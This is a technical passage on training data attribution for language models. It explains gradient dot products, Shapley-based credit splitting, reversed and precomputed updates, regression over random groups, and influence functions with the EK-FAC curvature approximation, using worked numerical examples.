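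The differences come from interactions between the passages, which a second-order expansion separates into two terms. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the two passages, $H_q$ the matrix of second derivatives of the target's loss, and $H_2$ the same matrix for the second passage's loss. Then

$$\text{joint gain} - \text{sum of separate gains} \approx -\eta^2\, g_1^\top H_q\, g_2$$

$$\text{sequential gain} - \text{joint gain} \approx -\eta^2\, g_q^\top H_2\, g_1$$

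The first difference arises because the target's probability has less room to rise once one passage has raised it, and the second because the first update changes the gradient of the second passage. At a learning rate of 0.2, the formulas predict losses of 0.0025 and 0.0050 nats, close to the actual 0.0025 and 0.0045. At a learning rate of 2, they predict 0.25 and 0.50, but the actual losses are 0.194 and 0.128, so the expansion is no longer accurate.

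Passages can interact even if they have nothing in common. Suppose one passage is $(1,0)$, the other is $(0,1)$ and the target is $(1,1)$. The passages' gradients are orthogonal, so learning one leaves the other's gradient unchanged, and sequential and joint updates give the same result. But at a learning rate of 2, each passage alone gains 0.380 nats and the two together gain 0.566 rather than 0.760, because both reduce the same target loss, which can only fall so far.

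Whether orthogonal updates interact depends on what the experimenter measures. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses no target text and scores a passage by how much closer its update brings the parameters to a reference point. With this score, the interaction between two passages in a batch is the inner product of their updates, which is zero when the updates are orthogonal.

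### Splitting a shared update

One update on a batch can provide scores for all the passages in it. If the update adds up their gradients, the first-order formula gives

$$\log p_{\theta^+}(q) - \log p_\theta(q) \approx \eta\, g_q\cdot\sum_{j} g_j = \sum_j \eta\, g_q\cdot g_j$$

so each passage's share of the gain is its own gradient dot product times the learning rate. Training programs usually average the gradients of a batch instead, which divides every share by the number of passages and leaves their ranking unchanged. To first order, a passage's share of the joint update is also its independent effect at the same effective learning rate. The formula needs a joint step short enough for the target's gradient to stay nearly constant, which is a stricter condition than the same requirement for each passage alone.

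Beyond first order, the passages interact and there is no single correct way to divide the total among them. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Each passage's share is the average change in the payoff when it joins the batch, taken over every possible order of adding the passages. Identical passages get equal shares, passages that never change the payoff get nothing, and the shares add up to the total.

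Computing this directly would mean testing every subset of the batch. Wang and colleagues show that the second-order approximation has a simple exact solution. Written as a gain in the target's log-probability, the value of passage $z$ in one step is

$$\phi_z = \eta\, g_q\cdot g_z - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_z^\top H_q \sum_{j\in B} g_j$$

where $B$ is the batch, including $z$. The first term is the first-order value. The second subtracts the curvature caused by the passage's own step, along with half of its interaction with every other passage in the batch. In-Run Data Shapley adds these values over all the steps in which the passage appears during one training run.

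For the two copies at a learning rate of 2, the first-order value is 0.5 nats each and the second-order value is 0.25. The exact Shapley value is 0.283, half of the joint gain, so the second-order correction removes most of the error in this case. The correction can also be too large. With $n$ copies in the batch at a learning rate of 0.2, the second-order formula gives each one $0.05 - 0.00125n$ nats. For 50 copies that is −0.0125 each, although together they raise the target's probability almost to 1 and the exact Shapley value of each is +0.0137.

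The sum in the formula covers only the passages in the current batch. Copies of a passage in other batches affect its value only through what the model has already learned from them. Wang and colleagues used batches of 16 sequences. Two copies from a large corpus would rarely fall in the same batch of that size, so the second-order correction would do little to divide credit among duplicates over the whole run.

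### Dot products from a single backward pass

The obvious way to calculate the dot products is to compute a separate gradient for every passage. This is slow because the backward pass, which computes gradients by working back from the loss through the network's layers, normally returns only the sum of the gradients over the batch. Wang and colleagues avoid computing separate gradients with a method they call the ghost dot-product, adapted from work on training with privacy guarantees.

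Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply an input vector by a matrix of weights. For a single token, the gradient for that matrix is the outer product of two much shorter vectors. One is the layer's input, $a$, and the other is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, $b$. The inner product of two such matrices is

$$(a_1 \otimes b_1)\cdot(a_2\otimes b_2) = (a_1\cdot a_2)\,(b_1\cdot b_2)$$

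Suppose $a_1 = (1,2)$, $b_1 = (3,0)$, $a_2 = (2,1)$ and $b_2 = (1,4)$. The first full gradient has rows $(3,0)$ and $(6,0)$, and the second has rows $(2,8)$ and $(1,4)$. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives 12. The shortcut gives the same result by multiplying $a_1 \cdot a_2 = 4$ by $b_1 \cdot b_2 = 3$. In a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, each full gradient has 589,824 entries, while each pair of short vectors has only 1,536.

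For texts with many tokens, the product becomes a sum over all pairs of a passage token and a target token, and the program adds the results from all layers. For two texts of $T$ tokens each, Wang and colleagues calculate that the shortcut uses less memory when $2T^2$ is smaller than the number of weights in the layer. For the layer described above, this is true at 256 tokens but not at 1,024, where it is better to form the layer's gradients directly. Both methods need only one backward pass.

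The program places the target text in the batch with the training passages and runs the backward pass on the total loss. It extracts the short vectors, computes each passage's dot product with the target, then updates the model using only the passages. The second-order term needs only one more backward pass, because $H_q$ multiplies the same summed gradient for every passage. In a test on GPT-2 small, the first-order version took about as long as ordinary training and the second-order version about twice as long. Computing separate gradients was over 30 times slower than either.

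These dot products can be computed during training only for targets chosen beforehand. For a new target, an investigator can run the same backward passes at a saved checkpoint without updating the model, but has to reprocess the passages. Storing every passage's gradient would avoid the reprocessing, but normally requires compression, such as the TensorSketch method used in *Step-Resolved Data Attribution for Looped Transformers*.

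Wang and colleagues tested the approximation on 20 random subsets of a batch, comparing the predicted change in the target's loss with the change after a real update. The first-order error was generally below 5% at a learning rate of 0.001 and below 10% at 0.0001. The second-order error was below 2% and 4%, respectively. The errors were larger at the smaller learning rate, probably because the changes in loss were so small that numerical error mattered more. These figures are averages that leave out the most extreme 20% of results. They are also for whole subsets, where errors for individual passages may cancel, so they are weaker evidence about the score of any single passage.

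In a larger experiment, GPT-2 small was trained on the Pile, a collection of text from many sources. The test was to find the originals of rewritten passages among about 320,000 training texts. In-Run Data Shapley ranked the original first for a light paraphrase and about 32nd for a heavier one. Keyword search did better on the heavier paraphrase, with an average rank of 1.6. When the target was a new text on a related topic, the original's average rank was 142 with the second-order version of In-Run Data Shapley and 20,917 with keyword search. These averages come from only three original passages.

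The method also gave negative total values to about 16% of the training texts, meaning that they made a held-out set of texts less probable. When Wang and colleagues removed these texts and retrained the model, it needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. Filtering by influence functions also sped up training, though slightly less. The scores were therefore useful for choosing data, but individual scores may still be inaccurate, since a filter can work well even if many of its scores are wrong.

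### When the optimizer is Adam

The formulas above assume plain gradient descent, but the model in those experiments was trained with AdamW. Adam rescales the gradient, so the step for a batch is not the sum of the steps for its passages. In the two-parameter model with empty running averages, a batch of two or a hundred identical passages produces the same first step as one passage, and the same gain of 0.566 nats at a learning rate of 2. Measuring two copies separately and adding the results would give 1.132 nats, twice the joint effect.

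In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restore additivity by treating the optimizer's running averages from earlier batches as fixed. They then replace the rescaling with a linear approximation around those averages, which lets them use short vectors again. On GPT-2 small, training with this method processed 87.9 sequences per second, compared with 92.4 for ordinary AdamW training and 25.6 when the program calculated a separate Adam update for each sequence. Memory use was almost the same as in ordinary training.

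Ding and colleagues compared the scores with explicit one-step Adam updates on single passages. The correlation was 0.999 for the full Adam formula and 0.843 for scores that assumed plain gradient descent. The faster linear approximation had a correlation of 0.980 with the full formula. They also report much lower correlations for plain-gradient scores, including 0.11, but that figure appears to come from comparing separate training runs, in which the models differ. The 0.843 better indicates whether plain dot products can stand in for Adam updates on the same model. Plain dot products may be good enough to pick out broad groups of helpful passages but can put individual passages in the wrong order.

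A high correlation does not guarantee that the scores are the right size either. The Adam score includes the effect of earlier gradients, which adds nearly the same amount to every passage's score and so hardly changes the ranking or the correlation. An experimenter who wants the passage's own effect still has to subtract that amount, as with single updates.

### Updating on the target instead

The gradient dot product is symmetric ($g_q\cdot g_z = g_z\cdot g_q$), so to first order, one step on the passage raises the target's log-probability by as much as one step on the target raises the passage's. An investigator with one target and a million passages can therefore update the model once, on the target, and measure which passages became more probable. The passages are all scored with the same parameters, so they can share batches, and none needs a backward pass.

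The two numbers match only if the update uses the target's total loss and the passages are scored with the same loss as in training. If training averages the loss over tokens, a total rise of 0.2 nats over a 100-token passage counts as 0.002.

Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* that this symmetry also holds approximately for full training. They compared how removing training data affects a model's predictions on a test example with how adding the test example to training affects its predictions on that training data. For logistic regression on three image datasets, the correlations were between 0.967 and 0.998. For a convolutional network, the effects of single images were too noisy to measure, so they compared 30 groups of images and found correlations between 0.855 and 0.975. They gave the groups different shares of wrong labels, from none to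 all, so the groups differed much more than ordinary passages do. The result is therefore less informative about ordinary passages.

Their algorithm updates the finished model on the test example and measures each training example's loss before and after. By default, it takes steps that make the test example less probable, because a well-trained model often has little left to learn from it. In a fact-tracing task with a language model, the algorithm was more than four times as fast as TracIn, which adds up gradient dot products from saved checkpoints, even though TracIn used only one layer.

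The algorithm was also much better than TracIn at finding exact copies. For an image classifier, it ranked the copy of a test image first in every case, while TracIn, using one checkpoint, did so in 2% of cases. A likely explanation is that TracIn used only part of the network, or that repeated steps on an image affect its copy more than the first-order formula predicts. Reversing the direction cannot explain the difference, since both directions give the same dot product. Ko and colleagues point out that other images can have larger gradients in a similar direction and so score higher than the copy. If those images do have larger effects, TracIn may still be measuring influence correctly when it ranks them above the copy.

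*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) applies the reversed test to whole generated sentences. Its method, DABGO, trains one copy of the model on the sentence for ten steps and takes ten steps in the opposite direction with a second copy. It then scores each training passage by the absolute difference between the passage's losses under the two copies. When the steps are small, this subtraction cancels the second-order error, as with the upward and downward steps in the previous section. DABGO also rescales the steps so that parameters important to the training data as a whole change less.

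They tested it on small GPT-2-style models trained on Wikipedia summaries and on books from Project Gutenberg. For each generated sentence, they took one training step on the highest-ranked passages and measured the absolute percentage change in the sentence's probability.

| Passages chosen by | Wikipedia, 1 passage | Wikipedia, 10 passages | Gutenberg, 1 passage | Gutenberg, 10 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
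| Random choice | 1.6 | 8.8 | 42.9 | 50.0 |
| BM25 keyword search | 159.1 | 57.0 | 75.7 | 103.0 |
| Gecko, a text-similarity model | 43.5 | 29.9 | 127.5 | 215.8 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 77.7 | 98.3 | 355.1 |

DABGO did best with ten passages, but with only one, keyword search did best on Wikipedia and Gecko did best on Gutenberg. On Wikipedia, taking steps in both directions also worked better than taking them in only one. With three passages, the change was 101.2% with both, 83.4% with only the steps that made the sentence less probable, and 22.5% with only the steps that made it more probable.

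Because the scores are absolute values, a passage that makes the sentence less probable gets the same score as one that makes it more probable by the same amount. The test also counts both as successes. A fall in probability can't exceed 100%, so an average change of 355.1% must include some large rises, but the smaller averages could combine rises and falls. Keeping the sign would distinguish the two without extra computation. Retraining without the selected passages provides more direct evidence. For four generated sentences from the Gutenberg model, removing DABGO's top 20, 50 or 100 passages raised the sentence's loss more than removing those chosen by the other methods.

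DABGO needs two passes over the training corpus for each target, which Berdoz and colleagues consider impractical for the largest models. A Jacobian-vector product can compute the first-order score in a single pass. It gives the rate at which each passage's loss changes as the parameters start to move in a chosen direction, here the target's gradient. *Scalable Levenberg-Marquardt Training Framework for Deep Learning* (2026), which uses Jacobian-vector products for a different purpose, explains that the operation takes one forward pass for a whole batch and stores no intermediate results for a backward pass. The model must process each text independently. Because the method takes no finite step, it avoids both curvature error and the rounding error that comes from computing a small difference between two large losses.

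### Where the symmetry fails

The two directions differ at second order. A step on the passage has the curvature term $-\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 g_z^\top H_q g_z$, and a step on the target has $-\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 g_q^\top H_z g_q$. These terms can be very different when one text is much more predictable than the other or has a much larger gradient.

The optimizer can break the symmetry so that even the sign of the effect depends on which text is trained on. In the earlier example with the passage $(3,-1)$ and the target $(1,2)$, a first Adam step on the passage lowered the target's log-probability by 0.105 nats. A first Adam step on the target, at the same learning rate, raises the passage's log-probability by 0.180 nats. Using the same fixed rescaling $P$ in both directions restores the first-order symmetry, because the score is then $\eta\, g_q^\top P g_z$ whichever text is trained on.

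Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, found that the reversed method, which takes steps against the target texts instead of the training data, is sensitive to the optimizer, batch size and number of steps. They estimated the influence of eight whole datasets on a 125-million-parameter model, using toxic text as the target, and compared their estimates with models retrained without each dataset. With Adam, the correlation was 0.42 for steps against the training data and 0.38 for steps against the target texts. With RMSProp, a related optimizer that does not average past gradients, the correlations were 0.42 and −0.23. The reversed method also worked badly when it processed the target texts one at a time, and with large batches it improved for a few steps before getting worse.

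This is consistent with the mathematics, because the two directions agree to first order only for a single step on all the texts at once. But Isonuma and Titov chose their settings using the same toxic-text test, and eight datasets are too few for a reliable correlation, so the exact figures matter less than the change of sign.

### Preparing the updates in advance

Reverse scoring suits an investigator with many passages and few targets. A company that wants to pay a few publishers whenever its model uses their work has the opposite problem, with few sources and perhaps billions of targets. Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, propose doing the updates beforehand. Starting from the finished model, they train briefly with one example given slightly more weight and again with slightly less, and store both changes in the parameters, $\Delta^+$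 and $\Delta^-$. The score for any later target takes two forward passes:

$$s(z,q) = \frac{\log p_{\theta+\Delta^+}(q) - \log p_{\theta+\Delta^-}(q)}{2\varepsilon/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\varepsilon$ is the change in the example's weight. If the simulation lasts only one step, the score is approximately $\eta\, g_q\cdot g_z$. With more steps, the rest of the training data starts to counteract the change, and the score approaches an influence function, under conditions that keep the simulation stable. A cheaper version simulates only the increase in weight and reverses its sign to get the decrease.

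For $N$ passages and $T$ steps, the preparation takes on the order of $N \times T$ gradient computations, and scoring $M$ targets takes $2N \times M$ forward passes. Storage is a more serious problem. One set of changes for a model with a billion parameters takes 2 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, so two sets for each of a million passages would take 4 petabytes. The method is more practical if each simulated update covers everything from one publisher, but the score then includes interactions between the publisher's texts and cannot be divided among them.

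Ma and Nyarko tested the method on a network with 110,000 parameters that recognizes handwritten digits. The method's scores correlated at 0.49 with the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data, but at only 0.022 with the effects of removing single examples. Other methods did no better on the same tests. The experiment supports using the method for large groups of examples in a small network, but does not show how well it would work on a language model.

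*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) makes small random changes to a model's parameters while keeping them near a good solution, and saves many of the resulting versions. It then measures the loss of every passage and target under each version. If a passage and a target tend to have low losses in the same versions, giving the passage more weight should make the target more probable. The estimated effect is the covariance of their losses. With $K$ versions, $N$ passages and $M$ targets, this takes $K \times (N+M)$ scorings, which is fewer than $N \times M$ when there are many passages and targets. The result estimates what more weight on the passage would do to a trained model, so it should not be expected to match the effect of one update.

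### Random groups and regression

Another approach is to update the model on random groups of passages and then estimate each passage's effect from the results. Datamodels, as Wang and colleagues describe them, do this with full training runs instead of updates. Researchers train thousands of models on different subsets of the data and fit a linear regression that predicts a model's output from which examples were in its training set. Each example's coefficient is its estimated effect.

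For one-step effects, an experimenter could update the same checkpoint on many random groups and fit

$$y_r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_{ri}\,c_i + \text{error}$$

Here $y_r$ is the target's gain after the update on group $r$, $x_{ri}$ is 1 if passage $i$ was in that group and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is the effect of passage $i$. Ordinary regression needs at least as many groups as passages to estimate all the effects, so it takes at least as many updates as testing each passage alone. It is more accurate because each passage contributes to about half of the measurements. With 1,000 well-balanced groups, the standard error of each effect is about one-sixteenth of the error in a single measurement.

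This helps only if the updates add the passages' gradients. Averaging over a group of 500 would make each passage's effect 500 times smaller, which would far outweigh the gain in accuracy. But adding 500 gradients of equal length makes the step about 22 times longer if they are orthogonal, and 500 times longer if they point the same way, so interactions between passages matter more. The regression then estimates each passage's average effect when combined with others, rather than its effect alone.

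If only a few passages have large effects, a method called sparse recovery can find them using fewer groups than there are passages. It looks for the smallest set of nonzero effects that explains the results. *STRIDE* (2026) applies this idea to training data attribution. Sparse recovery is less suited to cases where thousands of passages each contribute a little, as may happen with common facts or style.

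Interactions between groups can be large over a full training run. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) measured every combination of eight groups of examples in a model learning modular arithmetic. At one point in training, about 66% of the variation between combinations came from interactions, which adding up the groups' separate effects could not explain. By the end, this had fallen to about 22%. Some pairs of groups also switched between helping and hindering each other. These groups were large and the model saw them repeatedly, so the figures may not be typical of single passages in one step.

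*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) uses the second derivatives of the target to estimate a separate correction for every pair of passages. The method then chooses passages one by one, lowering the scores of candidates that overlap with those already chosen. A second-order calculation of this kind, applied to the two identical passages at a learning rate of 2, gives the first copy 0.375 nats and the second 0.125. The true figures for joint updates are 0.380 and 0.186. The correction is too large, but it correctly scores the second copy well below the first.

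### When batched scores are misleading

Near-duplicates are the most common problem. A list of the ten highest-scoring passages may contain ten versions of one text, and adding up their scores greatly overstates their combined effect. An investigator can group near-identical passages before scoring and run one joint update for each group. Large steps cause similar errors even without duplicates, because each passage that raises the target leaves less room for the others to raise it.

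Gradient clipping, a common safeguard in training, also breaks additivity. When the gradient is longer than a set limit, the training program shrinks it to that limit. Suppose the limit is 1, passage A has a gradient of length 4 and a dot product of 2 with the target, and passage B has a gradient of length 1 and a dot product of 1. Without clipping, A has twice the effect of B. If the program clips each passage separately, A's dot product falls to 0.5, and B has twice the effect of A. In a joint update, the program shrinks both by the same factor, so A still has twice the effect of B, but the size of each effect depends on the other passages in the batch. Isonuma and Titov turned clipping off for their tests. Someone estimating the effect of a real training step should keep it on and use the clipping factor from the whole batch.

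A small set of single updates is enough to detect most of these problems. The experimenter picks perhaps 200 passages at random, updates the original checkpoint on each one separately, and compares the measured effects with the batched scores. The single updates must use the same optimizer state and learning rate that the scores are meant to represent. The rank correlation shows whether the scores put passages in the right order. A plot of measured effects against scores shows whether the scores also have the right size and sign. The plot is needed because the first-order formula could rank every passage correctly and still overstate every effect by a third.

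Most random passages have almost no effect on a given target, so the sample should also include some of the highest-scoring passages, analysed separately. Effects smaller than the rounding error from a zero-learning-rate run can't be used to compare ranks. To test for interactions, the experimenter can update on a few pairs of high-scoring passages, both jointly and in sequence, and compare the gains with the sums of their separate effects. With 50 top passages and 50 pairs added to the random sample, the whole check takes 400 updates, regardless of how many passages the batched method has scored.

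## Correcting for the rest of the training data

A gradient dot product compares two texts but does not account for the rest of the corpus. The effect of removing a training text depends on the whole corpus, because the remaining texts still shape the model. Influence functions estimate this effect from the same two gradients and the curvature of the training loss, which measures how sharply the loss over the whole corpus rises as the parameters move away from their trained values.

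### Directions that many passages share

Passages that have only their language in common can have similar gradients. Training on nearly any English prose makes a model slightly better at predicting common words and punctuation, so a passage about sailing can have a positive dot product with a question about chemistry. Long passages make this worse because their gradients add up over more tokens. When Chang and colleagues ranked the 365 million passages of C4 by a version of the dot product, long and irrelevant passages often ranked highest. One training step on a top-ranked passage raised the target's probability by only 0.04 percentage points on average.

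Shared lessons like these also contribute little to the removal effect, because the model can learn them from millions of other passages.

Suppose a model has two parameters. The training loss has a curvature of 100 along the first, which many passages depend on, and 1 along the second, which few depend on. The target's gradient is (2, 1), passage A's is (3, 0) and passage B's is (0, 1). The dot products with the target's gradient are 6 for A and 1 for B. Dividing each parameter's contribution by its curvature gives 0.06 for A and 1 for B, so B now ranks above A. Removing A hardly moves the first parameter, because the rest of the data strongly constrain it, while removing B moves the second much further.

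### The mean of ten numbers

The same calculation works for a model with one parameter, $\theta$, and ten numbers as its training data. The loss for a number $x$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$, so the average loss is lowest when $\theta$ is the mean of the ten numbers. Suppose one of the numbers is 9 above the mean.

At the mean, the gradient of this number's loss is −9. Its loss has a weight of one tenth in the average, so removing it changes the gradient of the average loss by 0.9. Dividing this change by the curvature of the average loss, which is 1, and reversing the sign gives a predicted shift in $\theta$ of −0.9. The true shift is −1.0, because the other nine numbers are on average 1 below the old mean.

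The prediction falls short because it uses the curvature of all ten losses. The nine that remain account for only 0.9 of that curvature, and dividing −0.9 by 0.9 gives the true shift, −1.0. When the number removed is 9 above the mean of a thousand numbers, the formula predicts −0.009 and the true shift is −0.009009, so the error falls from 10% to 0.1%.

Going from the parameter to a prediction can add further error. Suppose the model assigns probabilities by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on $\theta$, and the target is a number 2 above the old mean. The target's gradient is −2, so the formula gives a removal effect of $(-2)\times(-0.9) = 1.8$ nats. The true effect is $\tfrac12\times 3^2 - \tfrac12\times 2^2 = 2.5$ nats. The formula leaves out the curvature of the target's loss, which matters here because a shift of 1 is large on this scale.

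### The influence function

For a model with many parameters, the derivation starts by reducing the weight of one passage. Let $\mathcal{J}(\theta)$ be the average loss over the $N$ training passages, and let

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathcal{J}(\theta) - \epsilon\, L(z,\theta)$$

where $L(z,\theta)$ is the loss on passage $z$. At $\epsilon = 0$ the minimum is the trained model, $\theta^\star$. At $\epsilon = 1/N$ the passage has dropped out of the average.

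At a minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$. Expanding the training loss to second order around $\theta^\star$ turns the left side into $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $\mathcal{J}$ and $\Delta$ is the shift in the parameters. The expansion has no first-order term because $\theta^\star$ is a minimum. For a small shift, the passage's gradient on the right stays close to its original value, $g_z$. Solving for the shift gives

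$$\Delta \approx \epsilon\, H^{-1} g_z$$

Setting $\epsilon = 1/N$ and projecting the shift on the target's gradient gives the influence function:

$$\text{removal effect} \approx \frac{1}{N}\; g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

The first-order formula for the one-step effect, $\eta\, g_q\cdot g_z$, contains the same two gradients, with a learning rate in place of $H^{-1}/N$. The difference is easiest to see along the Hessian's eigenvectors, a set of perpendicular directions $v_k$, each with its own curvature $\mu_k$:

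$$g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z = \sum_k \frac{(g_q\cdot v_k)(g_z\cdot v_k)}{\mu_k}$$

Each direction contributes to the ordinary dot product as well, but here the formula divides its contribution by the curvature.

Hampel introduced influence functions in robust statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. Multiplying $H^{-1}$ by $g_q$ first reduces computation, because an investigator can do this once for each target, then take the result's dot product with the gradient of every passage.

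### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the model has converged to a unique minimum and that the change is small. Language models usually don't have a unique minimum, because many of their parameters can vary together without changing the training loss. The curvature is zero along these directions, so the formula divides by zero.

Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the gradient is not zero and the curvature may be negative in some directions. Negative curvature reverses the sign of a direction's contribution. For these reasons, *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the classical formula as undefined for modern networks.

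The assumption that the change is small is least troublesome for a single passage, because it is only one of millions in the corpus. It becomes doubtful for a whole website or a thousand copies of one text.

The original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. Researchers have responded by modifying the formula and by studying what the modified version estimates.

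### What influence functions estimate in a neural network

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the difference between an influence estimate and real retraining into five parts:

- **Starting point.** Retraining starts from the original random parameters, but the formula describes a change from the trained ones.
- **Damping.** To avoid dividing by zero, researchers add a constant $\lambda$ to every curvature, which keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.
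- **Incomplete training.** A model that has not converged would change with more training even if no passage were missing.
- **Linearization.** The formula assumes that the parameters move in proportion to the passage's weight.
- **Solver error.** Computing $H^{-1}g_q$ for a large network requires an approximation.

They measured each part of the discrepancy by removing one random training example at a time, 20 times for each model, and comparing the outputs of the resulting networks. The starting point, damping and incomplete training accounted for most of the discrepancy. Linearization and solver error were at least ten times smaller for most networks. For one of the models, a two-layer language model trained on newspaper text, incomplete training was the largest part. In an image classifier, removing larger fractions of the data sharply increased the linearization error.

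Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give fairly accurate answers to a different question, which they call the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It describes the solution of

$$\arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N D_i(\theta,\theta_s) - \epsilon\, L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2$$

where $\theta_s$ are the parameters at which training stopped. $D_i$ is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions on training example $i$ have moved from its current ones. For the usual language-model loss, minimizing this term amounts to training the model on its own current predictions instead of the actual next tokens. The middle term makes the model worse at predicting the passage, and the last one penalizes any movement of the parameters.

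The method therefore estimates how the model would change if it unlearned the passage slightly while keeping its other predictions and its parameters as close as possible to their current values. The current parameters are already the best solution to this problem before the passage is down-weighted, so the model no longer needs to have converged. The penalty on changing the parameters also makes the solution unique near their current values.

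The table gives the correlation between influence estimates and the measured change in test loss for networks trained on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

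The correlations with retraining are based on so few removals that they are too noisy to interpret individually, but none is close to the agreement with the PBRF. That agreement is weaker when measured by rank correlation, which was 0.52 for LeNet and between 0.76 and 0.99 for the other networks.

A high correlation with the PBRF shows that the calculation is accurate, but the PBRF may not be what an investigator wants to know. Wei and colleagues object that its objective is unusual and designed to lie close to influence functions. Bae and colleagues had already argued that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not depend on the exact result of retraining. This is a reasonable defence for those uses, but it does not help someone who needs to know the effect of removing a text.

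### Further training as the common origin

Wei and colleagues derive both the gradient dot product and the influence function from the further-training effect. If the extra training is short, the parameters stay close to their final values, $\theta_f$. A Taylor expansion around $\theta_f$, with a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ on the parameter change $\Delta$, can then replace the training loss.

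Suppose the expansion stops at first order, and let $\nabla R$ be the gradient of the training loss summed over all passages. The best movement is $-\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\nabla R$ with the passage and $-\tfrac{1}{\lambda}(\nabla R - g_z)$ without it. The two differ by $\tfrac1\lambda g_z$, so the estimated effect is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\; g_q\cdot g_z$$

This is the gradient dot product, with $1/\lambda$ acting as a learning rate. Including the second-order term gives

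$$g_q^\top (H+\lambda I)^{-1}\big(g_z + H_z\,\Delta_D\big)$$

where $H$ now comes from the summed loss, so the factor $1/N$ disappears. $H_z$ is the Hessian of the passage's own loss, and $\Delta_D$ is the movement that further training on the full dataset would cause. If the model has converged, $\Delta_D$ is zero and the formula is the ordinary influence function with damping.

The extra term $H_z\Delta_D$ corrects for a model that has not converged. Suppose training on the ten numbers stopped when $\theta$ was 5 below the mean. The gradient for the high number is then −14 instead of −9, and the ordinary formula predicts a shift of −1.4 when the number is missing. Further training on all ten numbers would raise $\theta$ by 5, so the extra term adds 5 to the gradient and brings the prediction back to −0.9. The true difference between further training with and without the number is still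 −1.0.

For a model that has nearly converged, $g_z + H_z\Delta_D$ is approximately the passage's gradient after some more training on the full dataset, so an investigator could include the correction by training the model a little longer before computing the passages' gradients. The correction's practical value is uncertain because earlier methods omit it and Wei and colleagues also left it out of their main experiments. In those experiments, dot products agreed better with real further training at first, while influence functions agreed less closely but for longer.

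### Approximating the curvature

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has $10^{18}$ entries and would take up four million terabytes in 32-bit format, so every practical method replaces it with something smaller.

The Gauss-Newton approximation keeps the curvature that comes from the loss as a function of the model's outputs, and drops the part that comes from the outputs bending as the parameters change. What remains is

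$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[J^\top H_{\text{out}}\, J\big]$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and $H_{\text{out}}$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. For a language model's usual loss, this matrix never has negative curvature. It also equals the average of $gg^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient on text whose next tokens come from the model's own predictions. The curvature along a direction is therefore the average squared size of the gradients in that direction, so it is large where many texts have large gradients. This explains why dividing by curvature reduces the weight of shared directions.

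Damping then adds $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, which prevents division by zero. Larger values of $\lambda$ also weaken the correction. In the example with passages A and B, A scores 0.06 and B scores 1 without damping. With $\lambda = 10$ the scores are 0.055 and 0.091, so B's lead is much smaller. With $\lambda = 100$ they are 0.030 and 0.010, so A ranks first, as it does with the plain dot product. Two investigators can therefore get different rankings from the same model if they choose different values of $\lambda$.

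Most large-scale methods also treat each layer, or group of layers, separately and ignore the curvature between them. A passage's influence is then a sum of contributions from different parts of the network, which can indicate where the model stores what it learned. But the formula misses cases where a change in one layer makes up for a change in another.

Even with these simplifications, the curvature matrix of a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has about 348 billion entries. Koh and Liang avoided forming the matrix by using the LiSSA algorithm, which approaches $H^{-1}g_q$ in small steps. Each step requires at least as much computation as a gradient, and an accurate answer often takes thousands of steps for every target.

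### EK-FAC and the first large language models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, replaced the repeated steps with EK-FAC, an approximation that other researchers had developed for training neural networks. Like the ghost dot-product, it relies on the two short vectors that make up a linear layer's gradient for each token, the input $a$ and the output gradient $b$. If $a$ and $b$ varied independently, the layer's curvature matrix would factor into two small matrices, the average of $aa^\top$ and the average of $bb^\top$. The method has five steps:

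1. Run the model on a sample of training text, draw next tokens from its own predictions, and average $aa^\top$ and $bb^\top$ for each layer.
2. Find the eigenvectors of the two small matrices. Pairing them gives a full set of directions for the layer's weights.
3. Compute gradients for more sampled text and record their average squared size in each of these directions.
4. For each target, express its gradient in the same directions, divide each entry by the recorded value plus $\lambda$, and convert the result back.
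5. Take the dot product of the result with the gradient of every passage.

The third step distinguishes EK-FAC from its predecessor, K-FAC, which calculates the curvatures from the two small matrices alone. EK-FAC measures them directly, which partly corrects for the false assumption of independence and also accounts for tokens in the same passage having related gradients. For the 768-by-768 layer, EK-FAC stores about 1.8 million numbers instead of 348 billion.

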